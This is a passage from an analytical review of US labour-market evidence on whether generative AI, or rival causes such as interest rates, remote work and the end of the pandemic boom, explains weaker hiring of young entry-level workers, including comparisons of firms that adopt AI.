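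Layoffs of established workers are easier to detect in the data. To test this, Hyman and colleagues looked at six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Unemployment claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58 percent of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. A large wave of AI layoffs in California would therefore probably be visible in the claims data, which so far show none.

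*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports similar results from national workplace data covering 72 industries and workers of all ages. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost jobs no faster between late 2022 and early 2026 than over 2019–2022, and new workplaces added more jobs than these lost. Industries more exposed to AI lost slightly more jobs, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

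### Whether AI could have acted so soon

A fall in hires that began around the end of 2022 is hard to attribute to AI, because hardly any firms were using it then. Even in September 2023, the Census Bureau estimated that only 3.7 percent of firms used AI.

If the 12 percent decline that Tucker found was spread evenly over ten quarters, young employment in exposed industries was down roughly 3.6 percent by September 2023. If 3.7 percent of firms used AI and they were of average size, they would have had to lose nearly all of their young workers to produce that decline. Exposed industries used AI more than others, and some employees used chatbots without telling their employer. But even if firms with 15 percent of the jobs used AI, they would have had to lose about a quarter of their young workers within a year.

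Some employers may have hired fewer people because they expected AI to do the work later. It seems unlikely that enough of them did so within weeks of ChatGPT's release to change the national figures.

By 2025 the numbers are much easier to reconcile. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites figures showing that, between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of those hours. A 12 percent cut in young workers' employment would, as noted earlier, remove less than 1 percent of all jobs. Firms could do without that many people if they used most of the saved time to hire fewer beginners. The figures don't show that firms did this, but workers were using AI enough by then to make it possible.

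The sources also disagree about when the gap opened.

| Data and group | When a gap appears |
|---|---|
| QWI, hires at ages 22 to 24 (Tucker) | Immediately after ChatGPT's release |
| CPS, people entering the labor force at ages 20 to 24 (Atkinson and Yamco) | After November 2023 |
| CPS, new jobs at ages 22 to 25 (Anthropic) | 2024 |
| ADP, employment at ages 22 to 25, with the fullest controls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 2024 |
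| CPS, employment at ages 22 to 25 relative to older workers (Meng and Chen) | After mid-2025 |

The later dates fit the spread of AI better, but they also partly reflect the limited precision of the data. Meng and Chen estimate that before mid-2025 their CPS comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percent or more. In the QWI, their employment gap averaged −0.076 from early 2023 to mid-2025, then reached −0.156 in the second half of 2025.

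These dates may differ because something else started the decline and AI added to it later. Tucker finds signs that trends in exposed industries had shifted around the start of the pandemic, and attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to monetary policy. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, also find trends that began before ChatGPT. The abrupt drop in backfill hires is the best evidence for an immediate AI effect, but quarterly data can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from the effects of other changes around the end of 2022.

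### Similar gaps after 2001 and 2008

Meng and Chen applied the same ranking of industries to two earlier periods, each covering a recession and its aftermath. They used the 21 states with data for all three periods. The table gives changes in the logarithm of employment.

| | 2001 recession and after | 2008–09 recession and after | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
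| Ages 22 to 24, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Ages 35 to 44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Ages 35 to 44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

Young workers in the same industries fell behind by almost the same amount in 2001 and 2008, before AI systems like ChatGPT existed, so a gap of this size is not a distinctive sign of AI. Industries that rank high on AI exposure, such as software and finance, had their own crises in those years, and young people lost the most when those industries stopped hiring.

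The comparison doesn't rule out an effect from AI this time. Both earlier gaps followed recessions, and there has been no recession since ChatGPT's release. In exposed industries, employment of older workers fell in both earlier periods but grew slightly in the recent one, although that growth is too small to distinguish from zero. Meng and Chen also measured the gap over 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2007–2009 recession. In nearly all of them it was between −0.084 and +0.083, so the recent −0.178 is far outside the normal range. The cause could be AI or a hiring slump that resembles a recession for people looking for their first job.

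The CPS evidence on entrants fits the recession comparison less well. Atkinson and Yamco compared the recent fall in young people going straight into exposed jobs with past business cycles and concluded that it is not typical of a downturn. Both findings could be right, because Atkinson and Yamco measured entry into work, whereas the QWI gap also includes young people who already had jobs.

Meng and Chen also tested whether AI exposure itself matters or only the type of industry. They shuffled the "exposed" labels at random among all industries 999 times and almost never got a gap as large as the real one. When they shuffled the labels only within broad sectors, so that one branch of finance could swap with another but not with a branch of retail, about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. Much of the recent gap may therefore come from whole sectors that stopped hiring,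 rather than from the industries within them where AI can do the most.

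## Interest rates, remote work and other causes of weak entry-level hiring

Young workers in AI-exposed industries also fell behind after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, so a gap like the recent one can open without AI. By late 2022 the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, technology companies were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom, and many offices had adopted partly remote work. All three changes affected the white-collar occupations that score highest on AI exposure.

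One way to test a rival cause is to compare occupations that it should have affected equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on their sensitivity to interest rates, how often employers offer remote work, and the share of workers with a college degree. They then compared occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones that had similar scores. If interest rates caused the whole gap between the two groups, for example, the gap should disappear among occupations equally sensitive to rates.

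The table shows how much slower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
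| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Only the adjustment for education makes a large difference. But an adjustment is no more reliable than the score it uses, and the interest-rate score in particular is weak.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. A firm that postpones a project will often stop recruiting before it lays anyone off, which hurts people who don't have a job yet. If higher rates explain the gap, jobs exposed to AI should have started to fall behind in the spring of 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising rates.

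Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work for Google, argue that this is what happened. In data on 238 million online job ads, they found that openings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38 percent of workers in these occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet say these sectors are among the most sensitive to the cost of capital.

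Google sells AI products, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but researchers at the New York Fed also found that ads for exposed occupations began their relative decline before ChatGPT's release (as cited in Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*).

Iscenko and Curto Millet also note that AI tools for businesses arrived late, which fits the low use of AI in 2023 described earlier. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting companies build its chatbot technology into their own software that March, and it didn't launch a business version of ChatGPT until August.

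A general hiring freeze can look like a cut aimed at beginners. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers hire nobody and lay nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size, because younger colleagues replace the workers who age out of it.

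A smaller but lasting cut in hiring shrinks a firm's young workforce more slowly. Suppose a firm hires 25 people aged 22 every year and they all stay, so it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring only 20 a year, it will have 95 of these workers after one year, 90 after two and 80 after four, when the decline stops.

One of the main replies to the interest-rate explanation, made by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is that the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, including while they were falling. But a hiring cut that began in 2022 could still have been shrinking the youngest group in early 2026 if hiring stayed low after rates came down. That effect should be nearly complete by now, so if the gap is still growing in 2027, a cut made in 2022 can't be the reason.

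Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also reply that adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity hardly changes the gap. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they note that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap also appears in occupations with above-average and below-average sensitivity alike.

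The sensitivity score has serious limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries. It has less occupational detail than the AI scores and doesn't separate young workers from older ones. The 2022 increases may also have affected software and finance in ways that earlier increases did not. The adjustment therefore rules out the kind of interest-rate sensitivity seen in construction, which few people thought was the cause of the gap.

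Frank and colleagues got a very different result by using the interest rate itself. In their study of unemployment insurance claims, they let the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations vary with the Federal Reserve's main rate. Exposed workers' usual advantage over others shrank as the rate rose. When the model included this relationship, the period after ChatGPT's release had no significant extra effect on exposed occupations, whereas the estimated effect was large and highly significant when the relationship was left out.

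That is good evidence that a study can easily credit ChatGPT with an effect that began earlier, but weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. Rates were near zero in 2020 and 2021, when AI-exposed workers could keep their jobs by working from home, and they rose as the pandemic boom ended. The estimated effect of interest rates could therefore reflect the boom and its end. The unemployment claims also cover workers of all ages and miss most people looking for a first job.

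Tucker comes closest to measuring the effect of monetary policy on young workers. He looked at how employment in each industry responded to unexpected policy changes, which are less likely than expected ones to reflect something else happening in the economy. Industries with high AI exposure were not unusually sensitive to these surprises. Surprises through 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025, but Tucker found no evidence that they could explain the rapid fall in hires.

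If the quarter applies to his estimate of a 12 percent decline in exposed industries, interest rates account for up to 3 percentage points of that decline. Their full contribution could be larger, because the method leaves out the effect of rate increases that firms expected. Interest rates could plausibly explain when the decline began, but they are unlikely to explain most of its size.

### The end of the pandemic boom

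Some of the decline may be a return to normal after a hiring boom in office jobs. Ads for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then dropped. If the end of the boom explained the whole decline, AI-exposed jobs should have lost their pandemic gains and then stabilized.

Frank and colleagues used state unemployment records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers of all ages in each broad occupation group were to be claiming benefits. The risk is typically 20 to 80 percent lower in occupations exposed to AI. This gap grew in 2020 and 2021, shrank sharply from early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed groups, the risk was already rising before ChatGPT appeared, then settled near its pre-pandemic level.

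New graduates' prospects also worsened before ChatGPT's release. Using about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, Frank and colleagues found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were by then less likely than earlier classes to start in the jobs most exposed to AI. The class of 2022 was also less likely to start in better-paid jobs. Neither pattern changed abruptly when ChatGPT came out.

The end of the boom explains less of the decline among young workers on ADP payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. By mid-2020 this relative employment was 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It was back to about that level by November 2022 and 17 points below it by mid-2026. Of the 30-point fall from the peak, 13 points reversed the gain made during the boom.

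The 13 points therefore matter a lot if the decline is measured from 2020, but hardly at all if it is measured from November 2022, as in the Stanford study. The remaining 17 points need another explanation.

After a boom, hiring can also fall below its old level. Firms that hired too many beginners in 2021 now employ them as experienced workers in their late twenties, so they may need fewer new beginners. In that case, employment of people in their late twenties should have grown especially fast in jobs exposed to AI. In the ADP records, it grew about 5 points more slowly there than in the least exposed jobs, although that difference isn't statistically significant.

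Problems specific to technology companies don't explain much of the gap either. The gap is essentially unchanged when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. About one in ten college-educated workers is in a high-tech industry, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

In the same results, the gap is just as large without computer occupations, so a tax change that some people blame for weak hiring of programmers can't explain much of it. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once. This made developers more expensive in the short run. Frank and colleagues mention the rule as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

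Estimates of how many jobs are "missing" compared with the pre-pandemic trend are even more sensitive to the choice of baseline, because they depend on how fast one assumes these jobs would have grown.

If there were 60 million white-collar jobs in 2019, growth of 1.5 percent a year would bring the total to about 66.6 million seven years later, and growth of 1.2 percent would bring it to about 65.2 million. Changing the assumed growth rate by 0.3 percentage points therefore changes the estimated shortfall by about 1.4 million jobs. The years before the pandemic were part of a long economic expansion, so growth in that period may overstate how fast jobs would otherwise have grown since. An overall shortfall in white-collar jobs would also be weak evidence of AI's effect on young people.

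### Remote work

Beginners need more supervision than experienced staff, and they learn partly by watching colleagues and asking them questions. Remote work makes both harder. A firm that expects a new graduate to take up more of a manager's time and improve more slowly has a reason to hire someone experienced instead. If remote work is the cause, hiring of beginners should be weak in jobs that people can do from home, whether or not AI can do them, and hiring of experienced workers should not decline.

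*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires, drawn from online résumés, and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It measures the share of new hires who were junior and the share of ads that asked for no more than three years of experience. In all four countries, the junior share of hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. A purely American cause, such as the research tax rule, cannot easily explain a similar fall in four countries, but AI, remote work and higher interest rates reached all of them.

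The effects of AI exposure and remote work are hard to separate because they largely affect the same occupations. The rank correlation between occupations' AI exposure and their suitability for remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, so comparing these two occupations can't show which factor matters. Occupations that rank high on only one measure provide more useful evidence. Bank tellers and file clerks have high AI exposure but mostly can't work from home, while family therapists have low AI exposure and often can.

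Lambert and Schindler first estimated each factor's effect separately, then estimated both together so that each joint estimate compares occupations with similar exposure to the other factor. The figures show the change in the junior share of new hires for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

| | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-work exposure | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
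| AI exposure | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

When the analysis includes both AI and remote work, most of AI's apparent effect on hiring disappears, while the effect of remote work barely changes. Grouping the data by firm instead of by state gives similar results. The remote-work effect also holds in each of the four countries.

Measurement error could produce this result if the AI score is less accurate than the remote-work score, because when two causes overlap, statistical models tend to attribute the effect to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler found in simulations that even large random errors in the AI score would rarely cause this misattribution. But the errors may not be random. The score doesn't distinguish between jobs where AI replaces people and jobs where it assists them, and the ADP data show a decline among young workers only where people use AI for automation.

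Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. These firms shifted away from juniors by about another 1 to 1.3 percentage points compared with firms that had similar kinds of jobs but no such ads. They had no equivalent data on which firms used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that earlier research suggests firms with remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later, so some of the apparent effect of remote work could come from AI.

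Remote work plays a much smaller role in the ADP records. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for it using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap shrank by about 15 percent, from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home.

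The ADP study defines beginners by age, while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority level that a data company infers from job titles and work histories. A 24-year-old with a more senior title therefore counts as a beginner only in the ADP study. Online résumés may also include relatively few tellers and clerks, whose jobs are especially useful for separating the effects of AI from those of remote work.

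Even studies of similar job ads disagree about whether beginners did worse. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior ads in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after the spring of 2022. Lambert and Schindler found a clear shift toward ads that require more experience. Both studies used data from Lightcast, a company that collects online job ads, but they measured seniority differently. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's seniority labels, while Lambert and Schindler used the years of experience employers asked for. Many ads don't give a number of years, so Lambert and Schindler had to correct for the missing data statistically.

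The strongest evidence for how remote work hurts beginners comes from one Fortune 500 firm, studied in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026). Employees who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, and younger workers benefited most. The firm hired fewer inexperienced people when it closed its offices during the pandemic, then went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams whose members worked in different places.

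This comparison is useful because both kinds of team belonged to the same firm, faced the same interest rates and probably had similar access to AI tools. But it covers only one firm, with a stricter office policy than other technology companies.

Emanuel and colleagues also estimated the national effect of remote work. Average unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The rise was concentrated in occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering. In other occupations, the gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon returned to normal. They roughly calculate that remote work explains 64 percent of the increase.

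That share is 64 percent of a small increase, 0.6 percentage points, so it amounts to about 0.4 points. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 rose by 2 points between March 2019 and March 2026, from 3.6 to 5.6 percent, according to the New York Fed (2026). If remote work added 0.4 points for this group too, it would explain about a fifth of the rise. The comparison is rough because the age groups and periods differ.

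The shift to remote work matches the timing of some of the data but not all. The unemployment gap between young and older graduates in remote-friendly jobs opened with the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. But the sustained fall in the junior share of hires began later, in late 2022 according to Lambert and Schindler, or in early 2022 according to the economist David Deming in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Either date is at least a year and a half after offices closed. Lambert and Schindler suggest that employers changed whom they hired only once temporary remote arrangements had become permanent. The hiring boom of 2021 could also have hidden the effect of remote work.

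Remote work probably did reduce hiring of beginners. Fairlie and Wu's study of 2026 graduates also found some sign of this. Remote work explains about 15 percent or less of the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI in payroll records, but most of the gap in online résumés.

### Education

Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the payroll gap roughly in half, from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to a lead of about 3 points for exposed jobs, so the adjusted data are consistent with both the original gap and no gap.

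The estimate is imprecise because education and AI exposure are so closely linked. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates, so there are few good matches between exposed and unexposed jobs with similar shares of graduates.

Education could be a confounder, a separate cause that affects the same jobs. Employers may have hired fewer recent graduates because school closures during the pandemic left them less prepared, or because of some other problem in the graduate job market. If so, the smaller estimate of 9.1 points is more accurate, because it excludes a decline that AI did not cause.

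But education could also be part of how AI affects jobs. If AI is best at replacing the codified knowledge that people learn in college, it should hurt graduate jobs most. Suppose AI cuts young people's employment by 10 percent in every occupation that requires a degree and has no effect elsewhere. Their employment in graduate occupations would fall 10 percent relative to other occupations, but adjusting for education by comparing graduate occupations only with one another would show no gap and so miss a real effect of AI. An unrelated fall in demand for graduates would produce the same numbers, so the size of the adjusted gap can't show which explanation is right.

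Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also split jobs by the share of workers with degrees. Where more than 70 percent have one, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. Where fewer than 30 percent do, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. Problems among graduates can't explain the result for this second group, which includes receptionists and office clerks.

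The national figures described earlier also fit poorly with an education problem confined to graduates, because employment rates fell about as much among young people without degrees. Disrupted schooling could have hurt both groups, but it would less clearly explain why the damage was concentrated in jobs exposed to AI.

Frank and colleagues tested whether AI had made graduates' knowledge less useful. They used college syllabuses to estimate how much each graduate's courses covered work that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of this work found their first job slightly faster than others. One would expect them to take longer if AI had made their training redundant. But the syllabuses stop in 2017, and more capable or better-connected students may have chosen those courses, which could explain why they found jobs faster.

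### A general slowdown in hiring

Employers may be hiring fewer people of every kind, which hurts first-time jobseekers most. This would explain why household surveys show weakness among young people with and without degrees and in jobs that AI can't do. It doesn't explain as well why young workers in jobs exposed to AI did worse than other young workers, unless hiring slowed more in those jobs or their employers depend more on new graduates.

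William Rodgers and Alice Kassens tried to divide the decline among several causes in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026). Between April 2023 and December 2025, the unemployment rate for people aged 18 to 24 rose by 3.5 percentage points, and the share with a job fell by 2.2 points. The unemployment rate for people aged 25 to 64 rose by only 0.6 points, and the share with a job rose slightly.

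Rodgers and Kassens linked individual CPS responses to conditions in each person's state and month: total job openings, demand for AI skills, manufacturing employment, the foreign-born population and women's employment in the federal government. The fall in job openings explained the largest part of young people's losses. Demand for AI skills explained about a third of the rise in unemployment (roughly 1.2 percentage points) and 45 percent of the fall in the share with a job.

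The study counts job ads that ask for skills such as machine learning or generative AI, so this result doesn't show that AI replaced a third of the young people who became unemployed. The measure rises when a bank advertises for a machine-learning engineer, even if the bank hasn't replaced anyone. It also leaves out cases where a law firm gives routine research to a chatbot and stops recruiting assistants.

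Rodgers and Kassens argue that entry-level jobs are harder to get because employers now expect more skills from beginners. That could be an effect of AI, but a worker who needs to learn new skills is in a different position from one whose job no longer exists. Demand for AI skills also grew during the same years as other changes, such as the decline in technology hiring, so the model may attribute some of the effects of those changes to demand for AI skills.

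The results for recent college graduates suggest that the model has trouble separating the causes. Their unemployment rate rose by 1.98 points.

| Factor | Estimated effect on recent graduates' unemployment |
|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | +2.20 points |
| Demand for AI skills | +1.68 points |
| Decline in manufacturing | −1.60 points |
| Foreign-born population | −0.11 points |
| Women's federal employment | +0.01 points |

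In the model, falling job openings alone account for more than the entire rise in graduates' unemployment, and demand for AI skills accounts for another 85 percent. The total is close to the actual increase only because the decline in manufacturing is estimated to have reduced graduates' unemployment by 1.6 points. It seems unlikely that losing factory jobs helped graduates that much. More likely, these factors changed at similar times, which makes their effects hard to separate. The same problem could affect the one-third estimate for the wider age group.

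Job openings result from employers' decisions, so a fall in openings isn't a cause in the same way as a rise in interest rates. Employers may advertise fewer jobs because borrowing is expensive, because few of their staff are quitting or because AI is doing some of the work. Attributing most of young people's losses to fewer openings therefore identifies weak hiring as the problem but doesn't explain why employers are hiring less.

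### How much each cause could explain

The table lists the main estimates. The ranges for the payroll gap come from the two sets of ADP firms in the first table. The shares can't be added because the causes overlap and the estimates refer to different outcomes. Some are upper estimates, since adjusting for another cause can also remove part of AI's effect. AI doesn't necessarily explain what remains after the adjustments, either.

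| Cause | Outcome | Share it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Payroll gap at ages 22 to 25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 10% or less, using a weak measure |
| Interest rates | Relative fall in young people's employment in exposed industries through mid-2025 (Tucker) | Up to 25% |
| End of the pandemic boom | Fall in exposed jobs' relative position since mid-2020 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 13 of 30 points, but little of the fall since November 2022 |
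| Remote work | Payroll gap at ages 22 to 25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 4–15% |
| Remote work | Apparent effect of AI exposure on the junior share of hires (Lambert and Schindler) | About 70% |
| Remote work | 0.6-point rise in unemployment among graduates under 29 (Emanuel and colleagues) | 64% |
| Education | Payroll gap at ages 22 to 25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 49–69%, or less if AI works through education |
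| Interest rates, remote work and education together | Payroll gap at ages 22 to 25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 55–74%, with the same caution |
| Fewer job openings | Rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 (St. Louis Fed) | The largest share, though AI may be one reason for the fall in openings |
| Demand for AI skills | Rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 (St. Louis Fed) | About 33%, which doesn't measure replacement by AI |

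## Employment in firms that adopt AI

Most estimates so far are based on what AI could do in an occupation, not on whether employers use it, so a hiring freeze caused by something else, such as high interest rates, can look like an effect of AI. Comparing two software companies, one that uses AI and one that doesn't, reduces this problem because both face the same interest rates and a similar market for programmers. Studies that compare firms this way disagree about whether those using AI employ fewer beginners.

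### How a comparison of firms can mislead

Growing firms tend to adopt AI first. Suppose a firm would have expanded its staff by 10 percent without AI but expands it by only 6 percent with AI, while firms that don't use AI expand theirs by 2 percent. The adopter employs fewer people than it would have without AI, yet its staff still grows faster than the other firms'.

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied firms that bought GitHub Copilot. Their slides from July 2026 show that a simple comparison links adoption to 1.8 percent more software engineers. But adopters were already adding engineers before they bought the tool, and a better comparison of the same firms showed a large fall in hiring.

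Researchers can also misjudge which firms use AI. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 10 percent at firms that use it, but 40 of every 100 firms classified as non-adopters also use it. Junior employment in the comparison group then falls by 4 percent, and the measured effect is only about 6 percent.

Finally, jobs can move between firms. Suppose two firms each serve 100 customers with 100 workers. One adopts AI, needs 10 percent fewer workers per customer and wins 20 customers from its rival. It now employs 108 people and the rival employs 80. The adopter has grown, but the two firms together have lost 12 jobs.

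### Firms that advertise for AI staff

The main evidence that adopters employ fewer beginners comes from Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who will build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched 199 million job ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found about 603,000 that matched. They then used a language model to pick out the 132,000 that were for integrators and didn't just mention AI.

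By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 American firms in the data had placed such an ad. These firms made up 3.7 percent of the total but had 16 percent of the jobs. The employment figures came from LinkedIn résumés, which the data company Revelio Labs sorts into seven levels of seniority. Hosseini and Lichtinger treat the lowest two as junior.

Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed similar paths from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters and after six quarters was about 9 percent lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing. A comparison of junior with senior staff inside the same firm, which removes the effect of firm-wide shocks such as a loss of customers, showed a similar decline of about 9 percent. Among juniors at adopting firms, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed ones.

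The decline in junior employment is harder to attribute to AI because it began in the first quarter of 2023, before most adopters had placed their first integrator ad. Only about 30 firms a month had been placing one, so roughly 500 of the eventual 10,433 adopters had done so by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, though they say their data can't test this.

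They also tracked junior employment relative to the date of each firm's first integrator ad. It was stable for the eight quarters before the ad, began to fall about two quarters after it and was down 8 percent after eight quarters. This timing fits an AI effect much better. But the data end in early 2025, so only firms that adopted by early 2023 contribute to the eight-quarter figure, and they may not be typical.

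Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the decline mainly to slower hiring. Quarterly junior hiring at adopters fell by 4.0 hires relative to non-adopters, which they describe as a fall of about 80 percent. They calculate that percentage from the average for all firms, about five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired roughly 15 juniors per quarter, so their fall is closer to 25 percent.

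Even the figure of 4.0 may be too high, because it compares numbers of hires at firms of very different sizes. Suppose junior hiring fell by a third everywhere, from 15 to 10 at adopters and from 4 to 2.7 at non-adopters. Adopters would lose 3.7 more hires than non-adopters even if AI had no effect. A fall of that size is realistic, since Raymond and Dillon found that the monthly hiring rate at firms that never bought Copilot dropped from 2.7 to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024. The 9 percent decline in employment avoids this problem because it compares proportional changes. Junior separations also fell, so there is no sign that adopters pushed juniors out faster.

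Hosseini and Lichtinger checked two other explanations for the gap between junior and senior staff, interest rates and industry trends. Adopters had not been unusually sensitive to earlier interest-rate surprises, and the gap remained after adjusting for trends in each broad industry. But these checks don't separate AI from remote work, because firms with remote staff were later more likely to adopt AI.

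The effect is also small for the country as a whole. Adopters had 16 percent of all jobs in the data but only about 12 percent of junior jobs. A 9 percent cut in junior jobs at these firms would remove about 1 percent of all junior jobs, even if none of the affected juniors found work elsewhere. AI could explain a larger national shortfall in junior jobs only if it also reduced hiring at the many firms that use AI without advertising for an integrator.

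### Firms that pay for AI

A study of company spending suggests the opposite. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked payments made through Ramp, an expense-management company, to Revelio's employment records for 21,559 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio. Ramp markets its product as AI software for finance departments, so it benefits if businesses believe AI will help them grow.

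The study's best-known result, 10 percent employment growth in the two years after adoption, applies only to the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee, about $34 a month. Their total employment rose by 10.2 percent and their entry-level employment by 12.0 percent, relative to firms that would later spend at a similar rate but hadn't yet started. Among the other two-thirds, which spent about $3 per employee a month, neither total nor entry-level employment changed significantly.

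The heavy spenders averaged 27 employees when they adopted AI, about ten of them entry-level, so a 12 percent increase in entry-level staff is roughly one extra person per firm. The lighter spenders averaged 193 employees. Based on these averages and the number of firms in each group, heavy spenders had only about 5 percent of the workers at adopting firms. At the lighter spenders, which had the other 95 percent, the entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point, a small but statistically significant change.

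It is also unclear whether AI caused the growth. Headcount at the typical heavy spender had risen 8.9 percent in the year before adoption, compared with 1.6 percent at firms that never adopted. Comparing early adopters with later ones removes much, but not all, of this difference. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, total employment at heavy spenders already differed significantly from that of the comparison group. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire at the same time, without one causing the other. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted.

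When the researchers split the results by industry, the increase was significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. The paper nevertheless advises young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one using AI. Evidence from a small group of fast-growing technology firms is much too narrow to support that advice.

### Job ads and Danish records

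In a Federal Reserve note, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) found no sign that AI adoption reduces the number of jobs that firms advertise. They first compared 72 industries using the Census Bureau's figures on AI use between September 2023 and November 2025. They then followed about a million firms and measured adoption by the share of ads in which a firm asked for AI skills. Firms that asked for AI skills in a larger share of their ads posted slightly more jobs a month later, but the difference disappeared within a year. This pattern could arise because firms in the middle of a hiring drive are also more likely to advertise for AI specialists.

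The note covers all job ads, so it can't rule out a fall in ads for beginners. The industry results are also imprecise. For an industry where 10 percent of firms use AI, the six-month estimate is consistent with anything from a 4 percent fall in ads to a 3 percent rise. If a fifth of ads are for beginners, a 15 percent cut in those ads would lower the total by 3 percent, which could go unnoticed. Liu and Webber don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

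Counting ads or workers can also miss changes in the jobs themselves. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to judge what share of the work described in 9.4 million American job ads AI could do. That share rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period since the third quarter of 2023, they attribute about 52 percent of the decline to firms advertising different jobs and 39 percent to firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. Ads for junior jobs changed in both ways, so a firm could hire as many beginners as before but ask them to do different work. The researchers don't observe which firms use AI, so other causes could explain part of the change.

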